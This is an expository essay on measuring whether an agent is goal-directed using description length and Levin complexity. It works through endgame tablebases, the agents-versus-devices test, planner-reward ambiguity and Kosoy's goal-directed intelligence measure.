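An agent that is playing needs one move at a time, not the whole table. KT complexity already measures time this way, but it adds every step in full, and we can also take the logarithm of the time for one move. Suppose the planner searches afresh at each decision. "The time for one move" could then mean the slowest move, the average over an episode, or the average over all the histories in the table. At T = 20 these give very different numbers:

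| Time counted for the search | Steps at T = 20 | Logarithmic charge (bits) | Linear charge at λ = 2^(−30) (bits) | Goal cheaper under the linear charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table, in one sweep | 2^50 | 50 | 1,048,576 | T = 11 to 19 |
| Slowest decision | 2^50 | 50 | 1,048,576 | T = 11 to 19 |
| Average decision in an episode | 7.5 × 10^13 | 46 | 69,905 | T = 11 to 24 |
| Average over all histories | 2^31 | 31 | 2 | T = 11 onward |

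With random access, looking up one move in the table takes about 20 steps. This adds 4.3 bits under a logarithmic charge and almost nothing under the linear one.

If time is counted logarithmically, the crossover is at T = 11 in every row. The tie for single sequences also remains, to within about log₂ T bits, because the planner has to search the whole sequence before its first move.

If time is counted linearly, whether the goal's window ever closes depends on which average is used. Averaging over histories gives most of the weight to late, easy decisions because they fill most of the table, but an actual episode has only one first move and one last move. The average over an episode is therefore more realistic for an agent that must play whole episodes. If the agent has a strict time limit per move, the relevant measure is the time taken by its slowest decision.

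In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, José Hernández-Orallo extends Levin's measure from strings to policies that interact with a task, and he counts time per episode, which he calls a trial. A policy π on a task μ has the value

L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ),

where L is the length of the policy's program and S is the expected number of steps it takes per trial. The difficulty of the task is the smallest value that any acceptable policy achieves. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a policy is acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. In our example at T = 20, the searches of one episode add 50.4 bits, and twenty lookups in the table add 8.6, so his way of counting time leads to the same crossover as Kt.

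He rejects the slowest response as a measure of time, though an earlier version of the idea used it, because a single peak can make it very large. The exhaustive planner has such a peak, since its first move takes three quarters of the search time in an episode. He also objects to adding up or averaging the steps of every time cycle, because the result depends on how finely we divide time, and an agent that merely waits would still accumulate steps. His machines therefore have a "sleep" instruction that uses no computation. For instance, an agent that has to react to a signal could check for it ten times a second instead of a million. It would score reasonably well, and its time term would be up to about 17 bits lower.

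For sudoku, he expects the shortest policy to be an exhaustive search and the policy with the lowest Kt to be an efficient solver. This is plausible because a puzzle with 50 empty cells has 9^50 possible fillings, so trying them all adds about 158 bits to Kt. A better solver has a lower Kt if its extra instructions and the logarithm of its running time add up to less than that.

To allow for chance, he adds a term for the number of trials needed to confirm that a policy is acceptable. In one invented example, a 10-bit policy takes 200 steps per trial and the target score is 0.5. If the policy always scores 1, four trials are enough for 95% confidence, and the total is 19.6. If it always scores 0.51, the same confidence takes 93 trials, and the total rises to 24.2.

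The number of trials also affects how much search time matters. Over infinitely many trials, an agent could first test every possible program and then use the best one forever. Its average time per trial would be that of the program it found, as if the search had taken no time. Hernández-Orallo finds this unsatisfying and suggests limiting the number of trials, so that search time still adds to the average.

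### Computation done in advance

Chess endgame tables are a real example of a search run once and stored. They give the result of perfect play for every position with few pieces left. According to Lichess, a free chess server, the programs that build them work backwards from checkmate or known wins, and need the tables for smaller endings because a capture leads to one. This method combines a goal with a planner that uses dynamic programming.

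The largest complete set covers seven pieces. Ronald de Man wrote the software and Bojun Guo ran it. Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* puts the files at over 16.7 TiB, or about 1.5 × 10^14 bits. All the tables for three to six pieces together take 151 gigabytes, according to Guo (2018), in *7-men Syzygy attempt*, so adding one piece made the listing more than a hundred times longer. In the comments under Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, one reader gives the number of positions as 423,836,835,667,331. Another, who worked out that this means about 0.3 bits of storage per position, could hardly believe it. (With 16.7 TiB it is closer to 0.35.)

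We know the building time only roughly. Corbit, in *BIG NEWS! The 7 man syzygy tablebase files are complete*, thanks Guo for running his "titanic machine for five straight months", and Chessprogramming wiki also describes a five-month attempt, on hardware worth an estimated $90,000 or more. We have to assume the size of the generator program, which we take to be one megabyte (8 million bits), and the speed of the machine, which we take to be 10^12 steps per second. Five months then come to about 1.3 × 10^19 steps.

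| Charge for time | Generator, building time counted (bits) | Generator, building time not counted (bits) | Stored files (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (Kt) | 8,000,064 | 8,000,000 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| Linear, λ = 2^(−30) | 1.2 × 10^10 | 8,000,000 | 1.5 × 10^14 |

Counting the five months makes almost no difference under Kt, because they add only 64 bits. The assumed size of the generator matters more, but even a program a thousand times longer would be about 18,000 times shorter than the files.

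Under the linear charge, building time makes up nearly all of the generator's total, yet that total is still about 12,000 times smaller than the files' total. The exhaustive planner at T = 20 did much worse because it doesn't reuse results. On our assumptions, the generator takes about 31,000 steps per position. Its total would exceed the files' total only if λ were above about one bit per 88,000 steps.

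Whether to count building time depends on what we want to know. An explanation of where the tables came from should include it. For a player who already has the tables, the five months of building are over and a lookup is quick. But this player has to store 16.7 TiB, so crediting the player with both the short program and the fast lookup would be misleading. Hernández-Orallo addresses a similar problem by measuring a policy's program as it was before the trials began. Otherwise, a program could look extremely short by moving its code into memory.

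Sunehag deals with this by treating the building of a table and its use as two tasks and counting the work of each separately. He calls stored information "work-reducing" if it lowers the least work needed for the same result, with everything else held fixed. To credit the saving to earlier work, we have to choose a cut-off between preparation and use. The information must come from computation before the cut-off and still be in the system afterwards, and nobody may supply it again as part of the new task. A separate quantity, "acquisition depth", is the work of obtaining a system with the required abilities. The rules of chess determine every entry in an endgame table, so the table has a short description, but its acquisition depth is large.

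Information that reduces work can be short. One of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells containing zeros and ones. At every step, each cell adds the value of its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 = 0. Finding the value of a cell after T steps by straightforward simulation takes T(T + 1)/2 updates. But if T is a power of two, the contributions of the cells in between cancel, and the answer is the sum of the cell's starting value and that of the cell T places to the right. For T = 2^20, this replaces 550 billion updates with moving across about a million cells. If each update or move takes one step, the shortcut saves 19 bits under Kt and 512 bits under a linear charge of 2^(−30) bits per step. Finding and checking the shortcut is again a separate task.

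The benefit of preparation also depends on how often the agent uses the result. If time is counted linearly, building the endgame tables adds about 12 bits per lookup when spread over a billion lookups. If time is counted logarithmically, building them adds few bits in total, so spreading those bits over many lookups makes little difference.

### A finite record in place of a policy

Nobody observes a whole policy. What an observer has is a record of decisions, together with the observations that came before each one. Suppose the record contains n decisions between two actions, the observations are given, and the planner takes 2^50 steps per decision, as the exhaustive planner does for its first move at T = 20. Under Kt, the goal is cheaper than listing the decisions if

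1,500 + log₂(n × 2^50) < n + log₂ n.

The log₂ n terms cancel, leaving n > 1,550. The goal therefore gives the description with the lower Levin complexity after about 1,550 recorded decisions, which cover only about 0.15% of the million histories in the full table. The threshold is 1,525 under the speed prior and 1,500 under Kolmogorov complexity.

The planner's speed matters more here than it did for whole policies, because a record grows by only one bit per decision. Under Kt, each doubling of the planner's time per decision therefore postpones the crossover by one recorded decision. A planner that needed 2^500 steps per decision would reach the crossover only after 2,000 decisions. If time is instead counted linearly, at 2^(−30) bits per step, each decision adds about a million bits for search and saves one bit of listing, so the total for the goal and planner never falls below the total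 for the record.

At 20 decisions per episode, 1,550 decisions take 78 episodes. Every episode starts from the same empty history, and many begin with the same few gusts, so a listing can leave out the repeats. If the two gusts are equally likely each time, collecting 1,550 different entries takes nearly 120 episodes.

The record also has to come from many short episodes. In one long episode of n decisions, an exhaustive planner that looks ahead to the end adds about 2n bits for its search, while the listing takes only n bits, so lengthening the episode makes the goal look worse under Kt. The planner can avoid this only by looking a limited number of moves ahead or using the structure of the environment.

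### Mistakes

Real agents also make mistakes, and one error is enough to make an exact goal-plus-planner description fail. We can repair the description by adding a list of exceptions. With two actions, the list only has to say which decisions were exceptions, since the agent must then have taken the other action. If a fraction e of the n decisions are mistakes, a standard code needs about n × H(e) bits for this, where

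H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For 10,000 decisions with 5% errors, the exceptions add about 2,864 bits. The goal-plus-planner description then takes about 4,430 bits under Kt, less than half the 10,013 bits for the listing. The 4,430-bit total leaves out the dozen or so bits needed to state the number of errors.

The record has to be longer to make up for the exceptions. The threshold is now 1,550/(1 − H(e)):

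| Share of mistakes | Exceptions (bits per decision) | Decisions needed under Kt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,550 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 2,172 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 2,919 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 8,213 |
| 40% | 0.971 | about 53,400 |

At 50% the goal predicts no better than a coin flip, so no amount of data makes it worthwhile. These figures assume that the mistakes follow no pattern. If the agent made mistakes only after three gusts in the same direction, a short rule could replace the list of mistakes.

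For whole policies, a 5% error rate moves the crossover under Kt from T = 11 to T = 12. The number of exceptions doubles whenever the table doubles in length, so at longer horizons they make up most of the goal-plus-planner description, which can never shrink below about 29% of the table's length. Without errors, the ratio of the description's length to the table's falls towards zero.

Under Hernández-Orallo's tolerance, errors within the limit add nothing to the measured difficulty, and a policy that exceeds the limit doesn't qualify. He wants to know how hard it is to do a task well enough, not how hard it is to reproduce everything an agent did. In one of his examples, a test used on dolphins and sea lions, the subject has to pick the panel with fewer dots. A program can do this without counting, by sampling random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer points land on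 a dot. It scores about 87% with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50 and 75% with 10. Many animal studies accept 80%, so the 50-point version passes and its errors add nothing, whereas listing them as exceptions would take about 0.61 bits per decision.

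## Does the cheapest description show what the agent's goal is?

Even if we know an agent's whole policy and have somehow found its description with the lowest Levin complexity, that description may not show what the agent's goal is. It may not mention a goal at all, and when it does, very different goals may fit the same behaviour with almost the same number of bits. As before, we derived any figure without a named source from the definitions.

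### Short descriptions without a goal

An agent that moves right after every history has a table of 1,048,575 identical entries at T = 20. A loop of perhaps 50 bits prints them, and the running time adds about 20 bits to the Levin complexity. A commenter on Campolo's post about goals and short descriptions used this kind of agent as a counterexample, since its complexity is extremely low but the commenter would not call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, because the agent does nothing to ensure it can still take its favourite action when something goes wrong. Another commenter suggested that such a goal is too local because it concerns only the agent's own output, and Campolo found this distinction useful.

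*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* deals with such cases by restricting what can count as a goal. Shah calls an agent goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. "Human well-being" should count as a goal, but "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not. Without this restriction, our agent would count as goal-directed, because "move right" predicts its actions perfectly in every new circumstance. But Shah illustrates the restriction with examples and doesn't give a rule that a program could apply.

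The cart from the first example raises a different problem, because it has a plausible goal that the description with the lowest Levin complexity leaves out. If the rule "start by moving right, then always move against the latest gust" takes 100 bits, its Levin complexity at T = 20 is about 120 bits, compared with 1,550 bits for the goal and the exhaustive planner.

More varied evidence helps. If someone moves the charger to cell 5, the planner's moves change and the rule predicts the wrong ones, so a record that covers many charger positions needs a description that refers to the charger. "Always step towards the charger" predicts the moves as well as the search does and runs much faster. The cheapest description now mentions the right object, but it still doesn't contain a planner.

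### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison between rules and goals into a statistical test. A triangle moves in four directions on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description gives a reaction to each combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible reactions to each, there are 4^24 possible devices, or about 10^14. An agent description specifies a balloon as the goal, and a planner computes the best moves for reaching it. Both kinds of description allow for occasional deviations, and each kind starts with a probability of one half.

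Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gives to the observed moves. Dividing by ln 2 converts these numbers to bits:

| Behaviour | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
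| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Listing 25 moves at two bits each, with no theory behind them, takes 50 bits, and describing the circles by a goal takes more. The inefficient trip to the blue balloon still counts as the work of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions.

These results depend on which agents the experimenters allow. The switching triangle's agent description takes 44 bits if agents may change their goal. Without that option it takes 133 bits, and the device description takes fewer. The four goals also did not include "run in circles". Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective, since it reflects the observer's background knowledge.

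They also point out a problem with counting every program as a device and comparing program lengths. A device can contain an interpreter for agents, so the shortest device description is never longer than the agent description by more than the interpreter's length. Including the device's running time in the comparison greatly weakens this equivalence, because the time the device spends planning then counts too.

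A good description in terms of a goal doesn't show that the system plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, which plays at a high level without tree search. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. For a thermostat, the reactive rule and the goal are about equally simple, so description length gives little reason to prefer either.

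### Planner-reward pairs

So far we have paired each goal with a competent planner. Having to infer the planner from the behaviour too makes the problem much harder, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, given that people make systematic mistakes.

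In this setting, a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and a state can include the whole history. A planner p is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, even one that scores poorly on that reward function. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the environment and the entire policy, so further observation would add no information.

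Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. This alone is not surprising, and one might expect a preference for simple pairs to exclude such tricks. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore looked at how complex they are. They call the following three pairs degenerate:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
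| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π would take, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π would take, 0 for any other |

The greedy pair's reward function rewards the cart for moving right at the start, for moving left after a gust to the right, and so on through the table, but not for reaching the charger.

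These pairs are about as simple as the policy itself. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c.

Conversely, a program for π becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add a few instructions for the comparison and the greedy choice, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.

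The degenerate pairs are thus at most a constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which this constant is small.

The same argument applies to reversing a goal. If −p is the planner that negates its reward and then plans as p does, then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its description is only two negations longer. The cart might want to reach the charger and plan well, or it might want to avoid the charger and always choose the worst available move for doing so.

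Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate such reversals with a poker game. Alice has a hand that Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. If she wants money, she presumably thinks he doesn't have the tens, but if she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she presumably thinks he does. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

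This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, since all compatible pairs predict the same moves, but it matters to someone who wants to help. If the cart wants to reach the charger, we could help by moving the charger closer. If it wants to avoid the charger, we should take the charger away, and if it only wants to make the moves it already makes, there is nothing to improve. Armstrong distinguishes between predicting and helping in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. We take Dennett's intentional stance to predict behaviour, and what Armstrong calls the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that we can satisfy it.

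A helper that doesn't know the true reward could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### The degenerate pairs under a charge for time

A penalty on running time might rule out the degenerate pairs, because the greedy planner is inefficient. To find the best immediate reward, it has to check every action, and it runs π again for each check.

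Let Kt(π) be the Levin complexity of the policy. The indifferent pair runs π once and ignores its reward, so it takes Kt(π) + w bits, where w is the length of the extra instructions. The greedy pair runs π once for each of the a actions, so it takes about

Kt(π) + w + log₂ a.

The inefficiency adds one bit with two actions and ten bits with 1,024 actions. Suppose the description of a policy with the lowest Levin complexity at T = 20 is a 1,500-bit goal and planner plus 50 bits for the search, and w is 50 bits. The indifferent pair then takes about 1,600 bits and the greedy pair about 1,601. In this case the greedy pair's reward program contains the original goal and planner, because it must compute what the agent would do in order to reward it for doing that.

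No compatible pair can have a much lower Kt than π, because Kt includes the time it takes to apply the planner to the reward. Counting time therefore raises the total for every compatible pair as well as for π. It changes which program for π has the lowest total, but not how we may divide that program into a goal and a planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same conclusion in an appendix, for Kt and for a version that adds the running time in full. In the second version, running π several times could add many bits. In our example at T = 20, where each step adds 2^(−30) bits, a second run of the search would add another million. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the program that computes the reward. If the planner detects that the program only runs π and compares the result, it runs π once and returns the answer. The indifferent pair doesn't need this workaround.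 Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, but the steps are easy to follow.

Limiting the complexity of the goal alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two parts to be similar in complexity would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a pair could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the others, since such a mix can divide the complexity between reward and planner in any proportion.

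### Whether the sensible pair is more complex

The results so far do not rule out a sensible pair that is as simple as the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that no such pair exists for humans, but their arguments are informal.

They argue first that human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person would have to state how strong this effect is in each case, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are mistakes also vary between cultures, between people, and even in one person, depending on the order of the questions. Any division of behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands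 of years without finding a simple way to make this division.

One critic replied that none of this shows the sensible pair to be more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the simplest way to generate it may be to run the person's real planning process on the person's real goals. The degenerate pairs, which have to contain a program for the policy, would then be slightly more complex than the sensible pair. The critic also thought that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics. We can divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in a degenerate way, for instance with an empty beginning and a law that lists every event, yet physicists get good results by preferring simple theories.

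Armstrong answered that physicists mainly need to predict events, which corresponds to learning the policy, not dividing it into a planner and a goal. He also argued that a sensible pair determines how far the person falls short of the goal in almost every state, while the degenerate pairs give the same shortfall everywhere. Similarly, if two compressed files unpack to the same picture, and one of them also unpacks to a second, complicated picture, that file must be larger unless the second picture is easy to compute from the first.

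This argument doesn't apply to agents that plan perfectly, because their shortfall is zero in every state. For them, the critic's hypothesis is true whenever the goal and planner are the lowest-complexity program for the policy. The degenerate pairs then have a Levin complexity w bits higher, or 50 bits higher in our example. But a different programming language can easily change program lengths by more than that, so it could reverse the ranking. Armstrong also noted that two bits of extra information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but that others nearly as bad would replace them. By the time we had excluded all of those, we would have specified the right pair by hand.

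Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about likely goals or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of them.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy asks how much higher a policy's description cost is than that of the goal it serves, rather than looking for the policy's lowest-cost description.

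Campolo granted that a contrived reward can produce any policy, and Kosoy points out that beliefs can do the same, if the agent expects any other behaviour to lead to disaster. We could try to exclude such cases by requiring the policy to be much more complex than the goal and the beliefs. But if complexity is measured by program length alone, the policy appears unable to meet this requirement, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" describes it and is only a constant longer than the goal and the beliefs. Kosoy therefore counts computation as well.

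She represents a policy as a machine that has a finite memory, receives an observation at each step and returns an action. A Boolean circuit carries out one step of this machine, and a program P prints the circuit. The cost has five components:

| Resource | What it measures | How it enters the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Length of P | In full, at a price of 1 |
| Computation time | Size of the circuit | Logarithm times a price |
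| Computation space | Depth of the circuit or log of the number of memory states, whichever is larger | Times a price |
| Precomputation time | Time P takes to run | Logarithm times a price |
| Precomputation space | Memory P needs | Times a price |

The sum is the combined cost C. For a trained system, precomputation corresponds to training, and computation corresponds to running the system afterwards. Kosoy leaves the coefficients in the sum unspecified and allows some of them to be zero.

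A goal U also comes from a program that prints circuits, so it has a cost C(U) on the same scale. The agent's beliefs about its environment form a prior ζ, a probability distribution over what it will observe. Their cost D(ζ) measures how far ζ departs from a universal prior, which gives each environment a weight proportional to 2^(−C).

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

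C(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + C(U) + g.

So g is the complexity of the least complex policy that is equally successful, minus the complexity of the goal and the beliefs. Search time adds to the policy's complexity here, whereas in the earlier comparisons it added to the complexity of the goal-based explanation. A goal that takes a lot of computation to achieve therefore allows a larger g.

Since π is as successful as itself, g can't exceed C(π). For the examples, let C be program length plus the logarithm of total time, as in Kt. Then g is at most 70 for the agent that always moves right, and at most 120 for the cart because of its rule of thumb. The cart's limit holds even if its program contains a planner, since g depends only on the policy. The measure therefore gives a low value to both awkward cases from the beginning.

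### Why contrived rewards give no margin

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal doubted that it could exclude contrived rewards. For any policy, we can write a reward that favours following it, and a short wrapper turns that reward back into the policy. Any compression of the reward would then compress the policy too, so the commenter asked how C(π) could ever be much larger than C(U).

Kosoy agreed that this can't happen for the contrived reward. To reward an agent for doing what π does, a program has to compute what π does, so C(U) is about the same as C(π) and g is about zero. But other rewards may have much lower complexity than the policies that achieve them, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. The definition selects for a goal that gives a large margin, so it excludes the contrived one if a better one exists. If there is none, the policy has little or no goal-directed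 intelligence.

The definition also excludes the other degenerate pairs, because they leave no positive margin. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally successful, including "always move right", so the lowest Levin complexity among equally successful policies is close to zero. If we reverse a goal that π achieves perfectly, π becomes the worst possible policy, and every policy with low Levin complexity does at least as well.

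The definition can do this because it excludes some planners. It attributes a goal to an agent only if policies of lower complexity can't match the agent's success. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms this is a normative assumption, and it suits competent agents better than people. A person's policy may be extremely complex because of its biases, but if a simple policy would achieve the person's goals equally well, g is small for those goals.

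### How much exhaustive search limits the margin

A competent agent's g is also limited, because exhaustive search is always one way to match its success. Suppose an exhaustive planner has s bits of general planning instructions and evaluates N outcomes. Together with the goal and the beliefs, it costs at most about

C(U) + C(ζ) + s + log₂ N,

where C(ζ) is the cost of a program that computes the beliefs. The planner finds the best policy, which is at least as successful as π. The definition therefore implies

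g ≤ s + log₂ N + C(ζ) − D(ζ).

If C(ζ) and D(ζ) are about equal, g is at most s, the length of the planning instructions, plus the logarithm of the number of outcomes. With a actions, o observations and T decisions, this limit is s + T log₂(ao) bits. For two actions, two observations and s = 100, the limit is 140 bits at T = 20, although the policy's table has more than a million bits. The limit reaches 1,000 bits only at T = 450.

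Faster planners lower the limit on g. For the panel with 10,000 buttons and lamps, exhaustive search would allow a g of about 10,000. But Gaussian elimination takes about 10^12 steps, so the limit falls to 40 bits plus the length of its instructions. So g can be high only if no short program quickly finds a good policy for the goal.

The weight given to running time also matters. At T = 20, with a linear weight of 2^(−30) bits per step, the program we found with the lowest total, about 3,550 bits, stores the moves for the first ten decisions and searches for the rest. If the goal accounts for 1,400 of those bits, g could be as high as 2,150.

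The limit depends on several assumptions, including a finite horizon. An agent with unlimited time may need unlimited memory to act optimally, in which case no finite machine matches it. Kosoy calls such an agent perfectly goal-directed and sets its g to infinity. The limit also assumes that memory adds little to the complexity. An exhaustive search needs memory only in proportion to the horizon, but Kosoy's C adds the full amount of memory rather than its logarithm.

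The assumption that C(ζ) and D(ζ) are about equal is the least secure. It is reasonable for an agent that knows its environment, as ours do. But an agent can also start with the universal prior. Its D(ζ) is then zero because it doesn't depart from that prior, even though computing the prior may take an enormous amount of time.

This is also why Kosoy could correct her original claim that program length alone can't work. If C is Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior is Solomonoff's, which no program can compute. An exhaustive planner can't use it, so the short description "the best policy for these beliefs" no longer corresponds to any program. Policies with a large g can then exist even though computing time doesn't add to C, and a perfectly goal-directed policy must be uncomputable.

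Kosoy points out that switching to another universal computer changes this unbounded version only by a constant. Legg and Hutter's older measure of intelligence lacks this stability. For some universal computers, the agent with the highest score repeats one action forever, because it expects any other action to lead to an inescapable hell. It therefore behaves just like the agent that always moves right.

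### Do intelligent agents have well-defined goals?

Kosoy conjectured that agents with a high g have well-defined beliefs and goals, contrary to Armstrong's view that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Formally, she conjectured that for any goal U, beliefs ζ and small tolerance ε, there is a level g for which the following holds. If a policy has intelligence of at least g with respect to U and ζ, and also with respect to another goal and other beliefs, then the best policy for the second pair achieves U to within ε of the best possible result.

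The conjecture would allow two different goals to fit the same agent, as long as pursuing one also achieves the other. A commenter objected that this isn't enough to infer the agent's goal, since different goals can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she wanted to act on the goal, not identify it. For example, an observer might watch an agent that does as well as possible with limited computing power, then use more computing power to pursue the same goal.

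In the same reply, however, she wrote that she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work. So the conjecture doesn't currently answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

The limit from exhaustive search shows another weakness of the formal statement. When the limit applies to a particular U and ζ, we can choose a level g above it. No policy reaches that level with respect to U and ζ, so the statement is vacuously true for them. It has content only where the limit fails, such as for agents that have an unlimited horizon or whose beliefs are much harder to compute than we would expect from D(ζ). A useful version would have to apply to levels of g that real agents can reach.

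### Whether there is a fact about the goal

The approaches so far differ in how they find a goal, but they all assign one by comparing formal descriptions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such comparison measures an objective property of the agent. They mainly criticise the definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), by which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises the goal. The score is highest for a mouse that makes the only optimal moves towards a piece of cheese, and lowest for one that moves at random.

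Rajcic and Søgaard consider a maze without cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at finding cheese, so wandering looks the same as pursuing it. They also consider a maze where the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be directed at a goal it has no influence on, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as influence depends on how we set up the model. We can apply Kosoy's measure to both mazes without settling that question. All policies are equally successful, including the least complex one, so there is no margin.

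Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could only eat it later? In general, they ask how to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with n + 1.

Comparing the complexity of descriptions does give an answer. Suppose we have only ever seen the mouse look for cheese in the morning, and adding "before noon" to the goal takes 20 bits. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit favours the shorter goal by a factor of about a million. But this preference comes entirely from the prior. If the mouse really wants cheese only before noon, we will have the wrong description until someone offers it cheese in the afternoon. For "eat cheese" and "stop being hungry", the lengths may be so close that the choice of programming language determines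 which is shorter.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise the assumption that the agent is alone in its environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, a mouse that sees the other walk away has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. In our comparisons, the second mouse would be part of the description of the environment, which we didn't count. The first mouse's goal might seem to have low complexity only because that description already contained the second mouse's goal and planner.

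Xu and Rivera looked inside the agent instead, trying to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this works, because agents with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points into two groups and never had to act to bring about an outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that the classifiers reading the weights could be at fault.

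They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since the title of their paper calls its definition of agency relative, and Armstrong doesn't regard the division into planner and reward as a natural fact about the world either. But a relative measure need not be arbitrary. Once we fix the programming language, the description of the environment, the admissible planners and the weight given to running time, the number of bits for each goal is a mathematical fact. Two observers who made the same choices would therefore have to agree on whether the cart's charger appears in the description with the fewest bits.

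## Can the cheapest description be found?

Suppose one person describes an agent with a lookup table and another describes it with a goal and a planner. To decide which description has the lower total under Levin's measure, we only need the lengths and running times of the two programs. We don't need to know beforehand whether both stop, because if the first totals k bits and the second is |q| bits long, the second can only have a lower total if it finishes in fewer than 2^(k−|q|) steps. We can stop running it once it reaches that limit.

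All the crossover horizons so far come from comparisons of this kind. They show when a goal beats a table, but not that nothing else beats the goal. The cart's rule of thumb, "always move against the latest gust", was a rival that the comparison between goal and table left out. To rule out every rival, we need the Kt of the policy itself. (As before, figures without a named source are our own calculations.)

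### Why Kt is computable and K is not

To find K(x), we would have to know which short programs print x, but no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. In a talk on his work, Nicholas Brandt (2024) gives a short proof that no program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose a program could decide for any x whether K(x) is at least |x|. We could use it to build a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one that passes this test and is longer than the second program. Such a string exists, because every length has at least one string that no shorter program prints. But then the second program would be shorter than the string it prints, which contradicts the string having passed the test.

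The same argument fails for Kt. Going through all strings of ℓ bits takes at least 2^ℓ × ℓ steps, which adds at least ℓ + log₂ ℓ bits to the second program's total. That total is no lower than the Kt of the string the program prints, so there is no contradiction.

Kt is computable because a program that runs beyond a known limit can't have a lower total than one that copies x out. We can therefore run the phases of Levin search until x appears. Filan and colleagues count the steps. If every string of up to i bits gets its share of time in phase i, the first k phases take

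2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2

steps, so the time is exponential in Kt(x).

For the agent with two actions, two observations and T = 20, the 1,500-bit goal and exhaustive planner have a total of 1,550 bits. Running this description takes about 10^15 steps, but checking that no description has a lower total takes about 10^470 steps. Even for the cart's rule of thumb, which has a total of 120 bits, the check would take ten trillion years at 10^18 steps per second. A person who looks at the cart's table may spot the rule in a minute, but finding it only gives an upper bound on Kt.

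### Faster methods

Complexity theorists usually study the yes-or-no version of the problem, MKtP, which asks whether Kt(x) is at most s for a given string x and number s. The phases answer it in time exponential in the length of x. In October 2026, *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues) still described it as a longstanding open problem to prove that MKtP has no polynomial-time algorithm.

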